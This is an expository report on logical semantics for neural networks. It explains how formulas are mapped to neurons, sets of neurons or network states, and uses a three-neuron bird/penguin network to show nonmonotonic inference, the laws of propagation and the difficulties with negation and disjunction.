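# Model-theoretic semantics for neural networks: mapping logical formulas onto sets of neurons

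## What it means for a formula to be true of a neural network

A model-theoretic semantics for neural networks assigns parts or states of a network to the formulas of a logic and defines when a formula is true of that network. The idea goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose 1943 paper is usually credited with introducing neural networks, and who conceived of them as a type of logical system (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025, *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*). The current line of work started later. According to the timeline in *Logical Dynamics of Neural Network Learning* (Schultz Kisby, 2024), Balkenius and Gärdenfors noticed in 1991 that activation spreading through a network behaves like reasoning with rules that have exceptions, and the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proved a theorem to that effect in 2001. Others have since extended the approach to graded activations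 and to networks that learn.

### Formulas and what makes them true

d'Avila Garcez and Odense explain the logical side with a man and an apple. Let A stand for "Bob likes to eat apples", B for "Bob has an apple" and C for "Bob eats an apple". These are atoms, formulas with no logical parts. Connectives such as "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) build further formulas out of them, for instance (A ∧ B) → C: if Bob likes apples and has one, he eats one.

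A formula is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns a truth value to every atom. The connectives then determine the truth value of the whole formula: ¬A is true when A is false, A ∧ B is true when both A and B are true, and A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. The apple formula has three atoms, so there are 2³ = 8 interpretations. It is true under seven of them and false under the one where Bob likes apples, has one and doesn't eat it.

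A knowledge base is a set of formulas, and a model of it is an interpretation that makes every formula in the set true. This report uses "model" only in this logical sense, not in the machine-learning sense of a trained network. Take the knowledge base {A, B, (A ∧ B) → C}. Of the eight interpretations of A, B and C, two make both A and B true, and only the one where C is also true satisfies the third formula. A knowledge base entails whatever is true in all of its models, so this one entails C.

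Adding a premise never invalidates an entailment of this kind, because an extra formula can only remove models, and what was true in all of them is still true in those that are left. If we add "Bob has just had a tooth out", it still follows that he eats the apple. In everyday reasoning, a new premise can overturn a conclusion, and the same turns out to be true in neural networks.

The last logical notion is the denotation of a formula A, which is what A stands for. Philosophers often take it to be the set of possible worlds in which A is true. On this view, as Gärdenfors sets it out in *How Logic Emerges from the Dynamics of Information*, "and" corresponds to the intersection of two sets, "or" to their union and "not" to the complement. In the apple example, the denotation of A would contain the four interpretations that make A true. In a neural semantics, a formula stands instead for a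 set of neurons or, in some approaches, for a single neuron or a set of network states.

### Neurons, states and propagation

The simplest kind of neuron is either on or off. Connections link it to other neurons, and each connection has a weight, which is positive if the connection excites its target and negative if it inhibits it. A neuron fires, or switches on, when the weights of its incoming connections from neurons that are on add up to its threshold or more. *Neural logic programs and neural nets* (2024) defines a network as a finite directed graph with a weight on every edge and a threshold at every neuron. Most networks in practical use have graded activations, but much of the theory concerns the on/off case, where activation corresponds directly to true and false.

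A state of the network is the activation of all its neurons at one moment. If each neuron is either on or off, a state can be written as a row of zeros and ones, so a network of six neurons has 2⁶ = 64 possible states. A state can also be written as the set of neurons that are on. If the neurons are b, p and f, in that order, the row (0, 1, 1) and the set {p, f} describe the same state. The semantics depends on treating states as sets. Formulas also denote sets of neurons, so one can check whether a state contains the set that a formula denotes.

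It remains to say how one state leads to another. Prop(S), the propagation of S, is the set of neurons that are on once activation has spread from S and settled. For feed-forward networks, in which no path of connections leads from a neuron back to itself, Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss define it layer by layer in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, drawing on Leitgeb. The layer of a neuron is the length of the longest path to it from a neuron without incoming connections. The definition has two clauses:

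- A neuron in layer 0 belongs to Prop(S) exactly when it belongs to S.
- A neuron n in a higher layer belongs to Prop(S) when it belongs to S already, or when the sum of the weights W(m, n), taken over all neurons m in Prop(S) that connect to n, reaches the threshold of n.

The second clause defines Prop(S) recursively. This works because every neuron that connects to n lies in a lower layer, where membership in Prop(S) is already determined. One pass from the bottom layer to the top computes the whole set.

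Under this definition, the neurons in S stay on throughout, whatever inhibition reaches them, so S is always a subset of Prop(S). Gärdenfors calls this "clamping" the input, and he does it because some networks would otherwise switch off part of their input. The definition also rules out loops. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, Leitgeb gives a small network with loops in which one input makes two neurons turn on and off together endlessly, so propagation from that input has no result.

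### Birds and penguins in three neurons

The example from here on is a small network with three neurons, b, p and f. A connection of weight 1 runs from b to f, and one of weight −2 runs from p to f. A neuron fires when its input is at least 1. Neurons b and p are in layer 0 and f is in layer 1, so only f's input has to be calculated.

| Input S | Sum arriving at f | Prop(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | ∅ |
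| {b} | 1 | {b, f} |
| {p} | −2 | {p} |
| {b, p} | 1 − 2 = −1 | {b, p} |

The other four states already contain f, which then stays on regardless, so propagation leaves each of them as it is.

Let the formulas be bird = {b}, penguin = {b, p} and flies = {f}. "Penguin" gets two neurons because penguins are birds, so whatever switches on the penguin pattern should also switch on the bird pattern. The more specific concept therefore has the larger set, the reverse of possible-worlds semantics, where fewer worlds contain a penguin than contain a bird.

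We can use propagation and denotations to define a conditional, φ ⇒ ψ, read as "φs are typically ψs". It is true of a network when Prop(φ) ⊇ ψ, that is, when propagating φ's neurons switches on all of ψ's. Schultz Kisby and colleagues also read it as "the net classifies φ as ψ". In the example, bird ⇒ flies is true because Prop(bird) is {b, f}, which contains f. The conditional penguin ⇒ bird is also true, but penguin ⇒ flies is false because {b, p} propagates to itself and f stays off. Adding the penguin neuron to the bird neuron removes a conclusion, whereas a new premise about Bob could never remove one. Logicians call this kind of inference nonmonotonic, and the conditional defeasible.

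The failure of penguin ⇒ flies means only that f stays off in this network. It doesn't establish that "penguins typically don't fly" is true, because whether penguin ⇒ ¬flies holds depends on which neurons ¬flies contains, and those haven't been specified so far.

Similar examples appear in the literature. Gärdenfors uses four neurons, one of which inhibits another more strongly than a third excites it, so a larger input can remove a conclusion. Leitgeb's version has an extra neuron for wings, and his penguin neuron blocks the connection from the bird neuron to the flight neuron without inhibiting the flight neuron itself. Given "bird" as input, his network settles with the wings and flight neurons both on. When "penguin" is added, the wings neuron stays on but the flight neuron does not. *The Logic of Hebbian Learning* (Kisby, Blanco and Moss, 2022) uses eight neurons, five of which take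 in a much simplified picture of an animal.

### True of the world, of a state, or of the network

Suppose a camera feeds the three-neuron network and an ostrich walks past. Neuron b comes on but p does not, and activation spreads to {b, f}. Saying that something is "true" here could mean three things, which are not equivalent.

This animal does not fly, but the formula "flies" is true of the network's present state because all the neurons for "flies" are on. Leitgeb uses this test for what he calls factual beliefs: a network believes φ in a state s if and only if all of φ's neurons are on in s. The formula bird ⇒ flies is true of the network as a whole. Leitgeb calls this a normic belief, one about what is normally the case, and locates it in the network's connections. It therefore lasts until somebody changes those connections, whereas a factual belief changes with the next animal.

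Which formulas are true in a state does not determine which are true of the network. In the state {b, p, f}, "penguin" and "flies" are both true and the state is stable, yet penguin ⇒ flies is false of the network. Something outside the network must have switched f on. The formula bird ⇒ flies would be true of this network even if no camera ever showed it a bird, since the conditional describes what would happen on that input. Neither kind of truth determines what is true of the outside world. Lowering the weight from b to f to 0.5 makes bird ⇒ flies false of the network but does not change whether birds fly.

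In Leitgeb's definition of the conditional, for φ ⇒ ψ to be true of a network, ψ must be true of the state that results from starting with only φ's neurons on. He describes this as the case where φ is all that the network believes. Without this restriction, the state {b, p} would count as a bird that doesn't fly. Penguins would then make bird ⇒ flies false, and in the same way no rule with exceptions could be true of any network.

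The conditional is only one way to define truth for a whole network. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) instead uses the states in which a network ends up. Its example has two neurons, each with a constant input of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and one of weight −1.5 to the other. A neuron is on at the next step if its total input is positive. When both are off, both totals are 2, so both come on. When both are on, both totals are 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so both go off. When only one is on, the totals are 1 and 0.5, so both come on and the network joins the same cycle. Let the first neuron stand for the atom A and the second for B. In the long run the two atoms are always true together or false together, so the network makes (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B) true, although it makes neither A nor ¬A true. This formula is a claim about every state that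 the network keeps returning to, with no premise or conclusion, and a network could satisfy it without making any interesting conditional true.

### A network as a model, and a logic as a description

Logicians have used these definitions for two purposes. One is to treat networks as the models of a logic. Leitgeb starts from other logicians' systems of rules for defeasible conditionals and shows that the rules of each system match what a certain class of networks makes true. The networks play the role that truth assignments played in the example of Bob and his apple. In this kind of work, logicians stipulate what the atoms denote. Kisby and colleagues assume agreement on which neurons encode, say, the colour pink, and add that this is "a major unresolved empirical issue". The assumption does not affect their theorems, which hold for any choice of neurons.

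The other purpose is to describe a network that already exists. In *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) give a logical semantics for multilayer perceptrons, the standard feed-forward networks, "as such", and say they are not developing a new neural model for symbolic reasoning. They suggest the semantics may help explain what those networks do. In *Toward a Logic for Neural Networks*, Hornischer (2019) wants a general language for reasoning about systems whose workings nobody fully understands. He treats a network as a set of states with a rule for passing from one to the next, and his logic is for reasoning about where such a system is heading and how it got there. Because the logic describes the network's own behaviour, it doesn't require any neuron to stand for a concept such as "bird".

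When the aim is to identify the neurons that represent birds in a trained network, the stipulation that *bird* denotes a particular set of neurons becomes a hypothesis, which can be wrong. A theorem about a class of networks guarantees that, given the denotations, the conditionals read off any network in that class obey certain laws, but not that the set labelled *bird* has anything to do with birds. If the label is wrong, the conditionals are still true of the network in the technical sense, but they are useless as an account of how it processes information about birds.

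### When is it inference?

Gärdenfors thinks that the spread of activation in the three-neuron network and its inference that a bird flies are one process under two descriptions. The first description follows activity from neuron to neuron. The second covers only what the input and output represent and how the two are related. He insists that inference exists only under the second description, and that looking for it among the neurons is a category error. He concedes that his account fits a remark by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about "activated associations which mimic inference, concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'".

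Gärdenfors points out that an ordinary digital computer, like a neural network, manipulates symbols only under an interpretation, one that takes certain currents as ones and others as zeros. If needing an interpretation meant that a system couldn't make inferences, computers couldn't make them either. But engineers design a computer's circuits to keep the currents clearly within one range or the other, so that the interpretation still works under disturbance, whereas nobody designs a trained network so that a set of its neurons will mean "bird".

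Without restrictions on how formulas are assigned to neurons, every network represents every knowledge base, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn. The claim "this network infers ψ from φ" therefore needs more support than the existence of some assignment that makes it true. First, there should be grounds for the denotations of φ and ψ that do not already assume the inference. Second, the steps from premises to conclusions should obey the laws of some recognisable logic, as propagation in on/off feed-forward networks does. Third, φ's neurons should cause the activity of ψ's, rather than merely tend to be on at the same time. This causal link can be checked in the toy network by looking at the weight from b to f, but checking it in a trained network with many layers takes an experiment.

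## Choosing what a formula denotes: one neuron, a set of neurons or a set of states

One has to decide whether a formula denotes a single neuron, a set of neurons or a set of network states before asking which neurons stand for "bird". A network of three on/off neurons has 2³ = 8 sets of neurons and 8 states, and those states form 2⁸ = 256 sets. It can therefore give different denotations to at most 3 atoms using single neurons, 8 formulas using sets of neurons, and 256 formulas using sets of states. The denotations also have to give "and" and "not" their usual meanings and work with propagation, so these counts aren't enough to make the choice.

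### One neuron per atom

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, assigned a proposition to each neuron because a neuron either fires or does not, just as a proposition is either true or false. They measured time in steps of one synaptic delay, the time a signal takes to cross from one neuron to the next. A neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. The statement "this neuron fires now" is therefore equivalent to a formula about which of its input neurons fired one step earlier.

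Their worked example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a sensation of heat, while one that stays longer produces only a sensation of cold. Let H and C be the receptors for heat and cold, and let two further neurons, Heat and Cold, stand for the sensations. McCulloch and Pitts require:

- Heat fires at time t exactly when H fired at t − 1, or C fired at t − 3 and not at t − 2.
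- Cold fires at time t exactly when C fired at both t − 2 and t − 1.

They build the network from the innermost part of these formulas outwards, using two helper neurons, here labelled R and Q. R fires one step after C does. Q fires if R fired one step earlier and C did not, so it fires just after a cold stimulus stops. Cold fires if R and C both fired one step earlier, and Heat fires if H or Q did. For a touch so brief that C fires only at step 0, the network runs as follows.

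| Step | C | R | Q | Heat | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | off | off | off |
| 1 | off | on | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | off | on | off | off |
| 3 | off | off | off | on | off |

If C fires at steps 0 and 1 instead, R and C are both on at step 1 and Cold comes on at step 2. The formulas also imply a moment of warmth at step 4, after the object has gone. McCulloch and Pitts do not discuss this.

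A single neuron, such as Q, can stand for a compound formula as well as for an atom. McCulloch and Pitts proved that in networks without loops this is possible for exactly those compounds that are false when all their atoms are false, because a neuron stays silent when all its inputs are silent. A neuron can therefore stand for "bird and not penguin" but not for "not bird". Half of the 256 truth functions of three atoms meet this condition. A neuron that is always on would remove the restriction, since "not bird" could then be built as "always on and not bird". McCulloch and Pitts add that indefinitely many networks realise any formula that meets the condition, so the formula does not determine the wiring.

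People who build networks from rules still use this assignment. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* gives an example of a small feed-forward network in which the neurons A, B and C stand for the atoms of the rules "C if A" and "C if B". Brains and trained networks aren't built from rules, so the assignment works for them only if there happens to be a neuron for each atom.

### The grandmother-cell objection

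Neuroscientists debated this using the term "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, and removes them from the brain of Portnoy, Philip Roth's mother-obsessed hero. Portnoy afterwards remembers a red dress but not who wore it, and the surgeon goes on to study grandmother cells. Jerzy Konorski, a neurophysiologist, had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons.

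The opposite view is ensemble coding. In this view, one neuron responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, another to several different old women, and only the pattern across all of them is specific to one grandmother. Horace Barlow argued against grandmother cells on the grounds that a percept has too many dimensions for a single cell to represent, and suggested that a small number of cells represent it together. The recordings that Gross reviews mostly support some kind of ensemble. Gross and his colleagues found neurons in the monkey's temporal cortex that respond selectively to faces, but even the most selective of these usually respond, more weakly, to a variety of faces. Exceptions include cells in the human hippocampus that are highly selective for individual faces.

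So neurons for single concepts may well exist. But assigning one neuron to each atom requires such a neuron for every atom in the language. If no neuron responds to penguins and nothing else, "penguin" has no denotation, even if the network as a whole reliably distinguishes penguins from other birds.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues write that neural network semantics avoids the problem by mapping formulas to states, that is, to sets of neurons. But using sets is not enough by itself, because a large set of neurons that all respond only to grandmother is still grandmother-cell coding. Lettvin's surgeon had to remove 18,000 cells, and Gross's definition explicitly allows many grandmother cells with the same response. An assignment departs from grandmother-cell coding when the sets overlap, so that one neuron helps to represent several things, as neuron b does for both "bird" and "penguin".

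### A set of neurons per formula

*Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 1991) uses schemata, which can represent objects, situations or actions. A schema is a list of activation levels, one for each neuron. A state represents the schema if every neuron is at least as active as the list requires. With on/off neurons, the list reduces to a set of neurons, and a state represents the schema if it contains that set. Other neurons may also be active, so the state {b, p} represents "bird" as well as "penguin".

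Balkenius and Gärdenfors also define the schema equivalently as the set of all states that reach the required levels, which they call a cone. The cone of bird = {b} consists of the four states {b}, {b, p}, {b, f} and {b, p, f}. Every set of neurons determines a set of states, but most sets of states correspond to no set of neurons, because the 8 sets of neurons yield only 8 of the 256 sets of states. This mismatch causes the difficulties with "not" and "or" described below.

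Kisby and colleagues turned the idea into truth clauses for a whole language in 2022:

- φ ∧ ψ is the union of φ and ψ.
- ¬φ is the complement of φ, all the neurons that are not in it.
- φ → ψ is true of the network when φ ⊇ ψ.
- φ ⇒ ψ keeps its condition, Prop(φ) ⊇ ψ.
- In general, a formula is true of the network when it denotes the empty set. The two conditionals denote the empty set if their condition holds, and the set of all neurons if it doesn't.

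Kisby and colleagues interpret "and" as the union of two sets of neurons, whereas possible-worlds semantics interprets it as the intersection of two sets of worlds. They defend this choice with Leitgeb's picture of neurons as detectors of elementary features. When a network is shown a red apple, the neurons for apple features and the neurons for red features both activate, so "red and an apple" denotes the union of both sets. Similarly, "every apple is red" holds if the apple set contains the red set, because detecting an apple then involves detecting red.

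The arrow → compares two denotations directly, whereas ⇒ first lets activation spread from the left-hand denotation. In the three-neuron network, penguin → bird is true because {b, p} contains {b}. However, bird → flies is false because {b} does not contain f, although bird ⇒ flies is true.

The feature-detector picture also explains why truth is the empty set. A formula with an empty denotation requires no feature, so every state satisfies it. An atom always denotes at least one neuron, so no atom by itself is true of the network. Kisby and colleagues accept this and think that such a formula can only be judged relative to a state of the network, as "flies" was in the ostrich example.

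"Or" is a problem because the clauses for "and" and "not" together make it the intersection. The formula bird ∨ flies denotes {b} ∩ {f} = ∅, so it is true of the network, and even the state with every neuron off satisfies it. Balkenius and Gärdenfors define disjunction in the same way but suggest reading it as a generalisation from two instances, which is a useful operation on concepts but isn't what "or" means. If the network had a further neuron e and "eagle" denoted {b, e}, the intersection of "penguin" and "eagle" would be {b}, which is "bird".

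### What "not bird" denotes

The formula ¬bird denotes {p, f}, the complement of {b}. This set contains flies = {f}, so ¬bird → flies is true of the network, which means that every non-bird flies. Running the network doesn't fix this, because {p, f} propagates to itself and so ¬bird ⇒ flies is also true. By the same clauses, everything that does not fly is a bird, because ¬flies = {b, p} contains {b}.

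The same problem arises in larger networks. The complement of φ contains ψ whenever φ and ψ share no neurons, so for any two concepts with separate neurons, everything that is not one counts as the other. This happens because a set of neurons can only require neurons to be on. Saying that something is not a bird means requiring b to be off, but the complement instead requires all the other neurons to be on. A stone that leaves all three neurons off therefore counts as neither a bird nor a non-bird, and the state {b, p, f} counts as both.

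The clauses settle whether penguin ⇒ ¬flies holds, which the example left open. Prop(penguin) is {b, p}, the same set as ¬flies, so "penguins typically don't fly" is true. But if we add a fourth neuron, c, which responds to cats and has no connections, ¬flies becomes {b, p, c}. Propagation from "penguin" does not reach c, so the formula becomes false, even though whether penguins fly should not depend on whether the network can also detect cats.

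Balkenius and Gärdenfors had already warned against reading the complement as negation. They say it reflects a lack of positive information, or an observation of "everything but" the schema, and they call it pointless to define implication from conjunction and complement. One remedy they mention is to give each neuron a partner that is on exactly when the original is off. If b⁻ is the partner of b, "not bird" can denote {b⁻}. That set does not contain f, so "every non-bird flies" is correctly false. However, this remedy changes the network and works smoothly only for concepts with one neuron. "Not penguin" would have to be {b⁻, p⁻}, which requires both b and p to be off, so a robin, with b on and p off, would not count as a non-penguin.

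### The 2024 clauses

*What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, by the same three authors, replaces these clauses with more conventional ones. "Not" is still the complement, but "and" is now the intersection, and a formula is true of the network when it denotes the set of all neurons. As a result, φ → ψ is true when φ ⊆ ψ, the reverse of the earlier condition. Schultz Kisby and colleagues suggest thinking of the network loosely as a possible-worlds model. Their conference poster, *Reduction Axioms for Iterated Hebbian Learning* (Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss, 2024), goes further by defining truth at a single neuron, so that a formula is true at exactly the neurons in its denotation. A neuron now acts as a world in which formulas hold, whereas in 2022 it was a feature that formulas required.

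The two sets of clauses are mirror images. Take any assignment under the 2022 clauses and replace the denotation of each atom by its complement:

| Clauses | bird | penguin | flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | {b} | {b, p} | {f} |
| 2024 | {p, f} | {f} | {b, p} |

Every formula built with "and" and "not" then has a 2024 denotation that is the complement of its 2022 denotation. This holds for negation because both versions take complements, and for conjunction because, by De Morgan's laws, the complement of a union is the intersection of the complements. The complement of the empty set is the set of all neurons, so a formula that is true in the 2022 version is also true in the 2024 version. Taking complements also reverses inclusion, so φ → ψ is true in one version exactly when it is true in the other.

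The match does not extend to formulas in which → is part of a larger formula. In the 2022 semantics, bird → flies fails, so it denotes all neurons, and its negation denotes the empty set and is true. In the 2024 semantics, → abbreviates a formula built from "and" and "not". Under the complemented assignment, bird → flies then denotes {b, p} and its negation denotes {f}, so neither is true.

The simple formulas keep their truth values, so the new clauses don't solve the problem with negation. Under the complemented assignment, ¬bird is {b} and flies is {b, p}. The first set is a subset of the second, so every non-bird still flies.

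Using the 2024 clauses with sets of feature detectors requires taking the complements of those sets first. If we keep bird = {b} and penguin = {b, p} and adopt only the new clauses, "every non-bird flies" is false, because {p, f} is not a subset of {f}. But "every penguin is a bird" also becomes false, and "every bird is a penguin" becomes true.

### The 2024 conditional

This matters for the defeasible conditional, where the 2024 paper's printed definitions do not match its explanation. The comparison below is this report's own calculation.

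The paper has an operator ⟨T⟩, and ⟨T⟩φ denotes Prop(φ). It defines a second operator, T, read as "typically", as the dual of the first, so Tφ is short for ¬⟨T⟩¬φ. The conditional φ ⇒ ψ is short for Tφ → ψ. Writing Sᶜ for the complement of S, we can unpack this in three steps:

1. ⟨T⟩¬φ denotes Prop(φᶜ).
2. Tφ therefore denotes the complement of Prop(φᶜ).
3. Tφ → ψ is true when that complement is a subset of ψ, which is the same as Prop(φᶜ) ⊇ ψᶜ.

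The paper's text, however, explains the conditional as Prop(φ) ⊇ ψ, without complements. The two conditions give different results with the usual denotations, bird = {b}, penguin = {b, p} and flies = {f}.

| Conditional | As printed: Prop(φᶜ) ⊇ ψᶜ | As explained: Prop(φ) ⊇ ψ |
|---|---|---|
| bird ⇒ flies | {p, f} ⊇ {b, p}: false | {b, f} ⊇ {f}: true |
| penguin ⇒ bird | {f} ⊇ {p, f}: false | {b, p} ⊇ {b}: true |
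| bird ⇒ penguin | {p, f} ⊇ {f}: true | {b, f} ⊇ {b, p}: false |
| penguin ⇒ flies | {f} ⊇ {b, p}: false | {b, p} ⊇ {f}: false |

Under the printed definitions, birds are typically penguins and don't typically fly. If each atom instead denotes the complement of its feature set, the condition for bird ⇒ flies becomes Prop({b}) ⊇ {f}, which is true and matches the 2022 condition. The printed definitions are therefore consistent, but they require atoms to denote complements, whereas the paper's own example of an atom is the set of neurons that represent the colour pink.

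Defining ⇒ directly by Prop(φ) ⊇ ψ would match the explanation, but φ ⇒ ψ could then no longer be short for Tφ → ψ. The two arrows would also use inclusion in opposite directions. With feature sets as atoms, penguin ⇒ bird would be true and penguin → bird would be false. Keeping the 2022 clauses avoids both problems, and this report's example network follows them.

No correction appears on the paper's page in the conference proceedings or on Schultz Kisby's home page. The version without complements also appears on the poster, in the conference talk and in the slides of Schultz Kisby's January 2024 workshop talk, which also include the intersection clauses. The discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's central equation about learning, because that equation refers directly to Prop and sets of neurons and doesn't use the conditional.

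### Overlapping patterns

Overlap distinguishes a set of neurons from a group of grandmother cells, and it also reduces the number of neurons needed. If each concept takes two neurons, four neurons can represent two concepts if no neuron is shared and six if sharing is allowed. With 100 neurons and five per concept, the limits are 20 concepts without sharing and about 75 million with it.

The cost shows when two concepts are active together. Number four neurons 1 to 4, and let the denotations be:

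- red = {1, 2}
- apple = {3, 4}
- green = {1, 3}
- pear = {2, 4}

"Red and an apple" denotes {1, 2} ∪ {3, 4} = {1, 2, 3, 4}. "Green and a pear" denotes {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4}, which is the same set. The two inputs put these four neurons in the same state, so no later layer can tell the inputs apart from these neurons alone. The logic can't distinguish the two descriptions either, so "every red apple is a green pear" is true under the 2022 clauses, whatever the network's weights are.

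Each of the four concepts is distinct on its own, so a test that presents one concept at a time would not reveal the problem. Such coincidences are rarer in larger networks with small patterns, but still possible. The example is plausible because trained networks contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. Avoiding overlap restores the distinction but requires separate neurons for every concept.

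### A set of states per formula

If a formula denotes the set of states in which it is true, the connectives behave as they do in possible-worlds semantics, with network states in place of worlds. Negation again takes the complement of a set, but the set now contains states rather than neurons. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* uses this approach, with an encoding function that assigns interpretations to each state.

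In the three-neuron network, let "bird" denote the four states in which b is on, and "flies" the four in which f is on. Then "not bird" denotes the other four: ∅, {p}, {f} and {p, f}. "Every non-bird flies" is false because f is off in ∅ and {p}. The stone, which leaves every neuron off, is now a non-bird. "Bird or flies" is true in six states and false in the two where b and f are both off. A contradiction is true in no state. Adding a cat neuron changes none of these results.

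This assignment still allows each atom to have its own neuron. If b, p and f each stand for one atom, every state fixes a truth value for all three atoms, and the formulas built from them express all 256 sets of states. The figure of 3 for single neurons includes only the atoms.

Sets of states can also separate the red apple from the green pear, but only if the network responds to them with different states. Suppose it settles in {1, 2, 3} for the apple and {2, 3, 4} for the pear. "Red" can then denote a set that includes the first state and not the second, even though no particular neurons stand for red.

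The main drawback of using a set of states is that propagation no longer applies directly. Prop starts from a single state, and a set of neurons gives it one. If "bird" denotes a set of states, there are four starting points. If f had to be on after propagation from all four, bird ⇒ flies would be false, because {b, p} leaves f off. If one starting state were enough, penguin ⇒ flies would be true, because {b, p, f} is a penguin state in which f stays on.

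Starting from the smallest state in the set gives the same results as before for "bird" and "penguin", but "bird or flies" has two smallest states, {b} and {f}, so another rule is needed to handle both. For "not bird", the smallest state has every neuron off, and that state would have to count as the typical non-bird. A semantics based on sets of states therefore needs an added account of which states are typical, which a set of neurons already provides.

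An arbitrary set of states also takes far more space to write down than a set of neurons. Ten neurons have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states. Ten zeros and ones are enough to specify a set of neurons, but an arbitrary set of states takes 1,024, one for each state. For a hundred neurons it takes about 10³⁰, so the set can only be given by a rule, such as "all states in which neuron 7 is on and neuron 12 is off", and that rule is itself a formula. An experimenter who wants to switch on a concept by hand can simply switch on the neurons in a set, but if the concept is a set of states, she must first choose one, possibly from an enormous number.

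## Reading inferences from the spread of activation

To check whether φ ⇒ ψ is true of a network, one can switch on φ's neurons, let activation settle and see whether all of ψ's neurons are on. A single run is enough to check any number of conclusions from the same premise.

In the bird network, "bird" leads to {b, f} and "penguin" to {b, p}. The network therefore infers that birds fly and that penguins are birds. It also infers that penguins don't fly, because {b, p} is the denotation of ¬flies.

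When the input grows from {b} (bird) to {b, p} (bird and penguin), Prop's output no longer contains f (flies), so Prop is not monotonic. Chaining also fails, because penguins are birds and birds fly, but penguins don't fly.

The weight of −2 from p to f is responsible. If we set it to 0, {b, p} propagates to {b, p, f}, and we can infer that penguins fly. In a network without negative weights, a neuron that reaches its threshold still reaches it when more neurons are on. Applying this layer by layer shows that Prop is monotonic, and Leitgeb states the corresponding result for his own networks. But a negative weight doesn't always remove a conclusion. If the weight from b to f were 3, f would receive 3 − 2 = 1 when b and p are on, and would still fire.

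### Four laws of propagation

Although Prop is not monotonic, it is far from arbitrary. Kisby and colleagues, following Leitgeb, list four laws that hold in every on/off feed-forward network:

- **Inclusion:** S ⊆ Prop(S). Neurons that the input switches on stay on.
- **Idempotence:** Prop(Prop(S)) = Prop(S). Once activation has settled, propagating again adds nothing.
- **Cumulativity:** if S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ Prop(S₁), then Prop(S₁) = Prop(S₂). Switching on neurons that would have come on anyway makes no difference.
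- **Loop:** if S₁ ⊆ Prop(S₀), S₂ ⊆ Prop(S₁) and so on up to Sₖ, and S₀ ⊆ Prop(Sₖ), then all these inputs propagate to the same set.

Idempotence is the special case of cumulativity where S₂ = Prop(S₁), and cumulativity follows from inclusion and the loop law for two inputs.

Loop has a short proof by layers. Suppose the runs from all the inputs agree on every layer below neuron n. Then n receives the same total in each run. If the total reaches the threshold, n is on in all of them. If it doesn't, n is on only in runs whose input contains it. In that case, if n belongs to one input, it belongs to the propagation of the input before it, and so to that input as well. Repeating this step around the cycle shows that n belongs to every input or to none, so the runs agree on n. The same argument covers the bottom layer, where there is no incoming total.

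The proof requires a network without cycles. For example, a network with cycles can have three neurons x, y and z with threshold 1, where x excites y, y excites z and z excites x, each with weight 1. Each neuron also inhibits the one that excites it, with weight −1. If we hold x on, y comes on, but z receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off, so the network settles in {x, y}. By symmetry, {y} leads to {y, z} and {z} leads to {z, x}, so the three results differ even though each input switches on the next.

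### The matching rules of inference

In 1990 Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor proposed several systems of rules that a sensible defeasible conditional might obey. Their system C, for "cumulative", consists of the first five rules below. Adding the sixth gives CL, for "loop-cumulative".

| Rule | Form | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | φ ⇒ φ | φs are typically φs. |
| Left Equivalence | From φ ↔ ψ and φ ⇒ χ, infer ψ ⇒ χ | Equivalent premises have the same conclusions. |
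| Right Weakening | From φ ⇒ ψ and ψ → χ, infer φ ⇒ χ | If φs are typically ψs and every ψ is a χ, φs are typically χs. |
| Cautious Cut | From φ ⇒ ψ and φ ∧ ψ ⇒ χ, infer φ ⇒ χ | A premise that one would have expected anyway is dispensable. |
| Cautious Monotonicity | From φ ⇒ ψ and φ ⇒ χ, infer φ ∧ ψ ⇒ χ | Confirming one expectation doesn't cancel another. |
| Loop | From φ₀ ⇒ φ₁, …, φₖ₋₁ ⇒ φₖ and φₖ ⇒ φ₀, infer φᵢ ⇒ φⱼ for any i and j | If the conditionals run in a circle, they hold between any two of its members. |

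Reflexivity is inclusion written as a conditional. Left Equivalence and Right Weakening follow from the denotations, because equivalent formulas denote the same set, and if every ψ is a χ, then ψ's set contains χ's. The two cautious rules follow from cumulativity. To derive Cautious Monotonicity, suppose that Prop(φ) contains the sets for both ψ and χ. Since "and" denotes a union, the set for φ ∧ ψ contains φ's set and is contained in Prop(φ). Cumulativity then makes Prop(φ ∧ ψ) equal to Prop(φ), which contains χ's set.

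Leitgeb's version of the penguin network, which has an extra neuron for wings, infers both flight and wings from "bird". Adding "it flies" preserves the inference to wings, as Cautious Monotonicity requires. The rule does not guarantee that the inference to flight still holds after adding "penguin", because the network does not infer "penguin" from "bird".

### Where "or" fails

CL lacks the rule Or, which many logicians would also want. Or lets one infer φ ∨ ψ ⇒ χ from φ ⇒ χ and ψ ⇒ χ. For example, if albatrosses typically fly and crows typically fly, then anything that is an albatross or a crow should typically fly.

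Suppose neurons a and c stand for "albatross" and "crow", and each excites f with weight 1. Either neuron alone switches f on, so both conditionals are true. Under the feature clauses, however, "albatross or crow" denotes {a} ∩ {c}, which is empty. The empty set activates nothing, so f stays off and the conditional for the disjunction is false.

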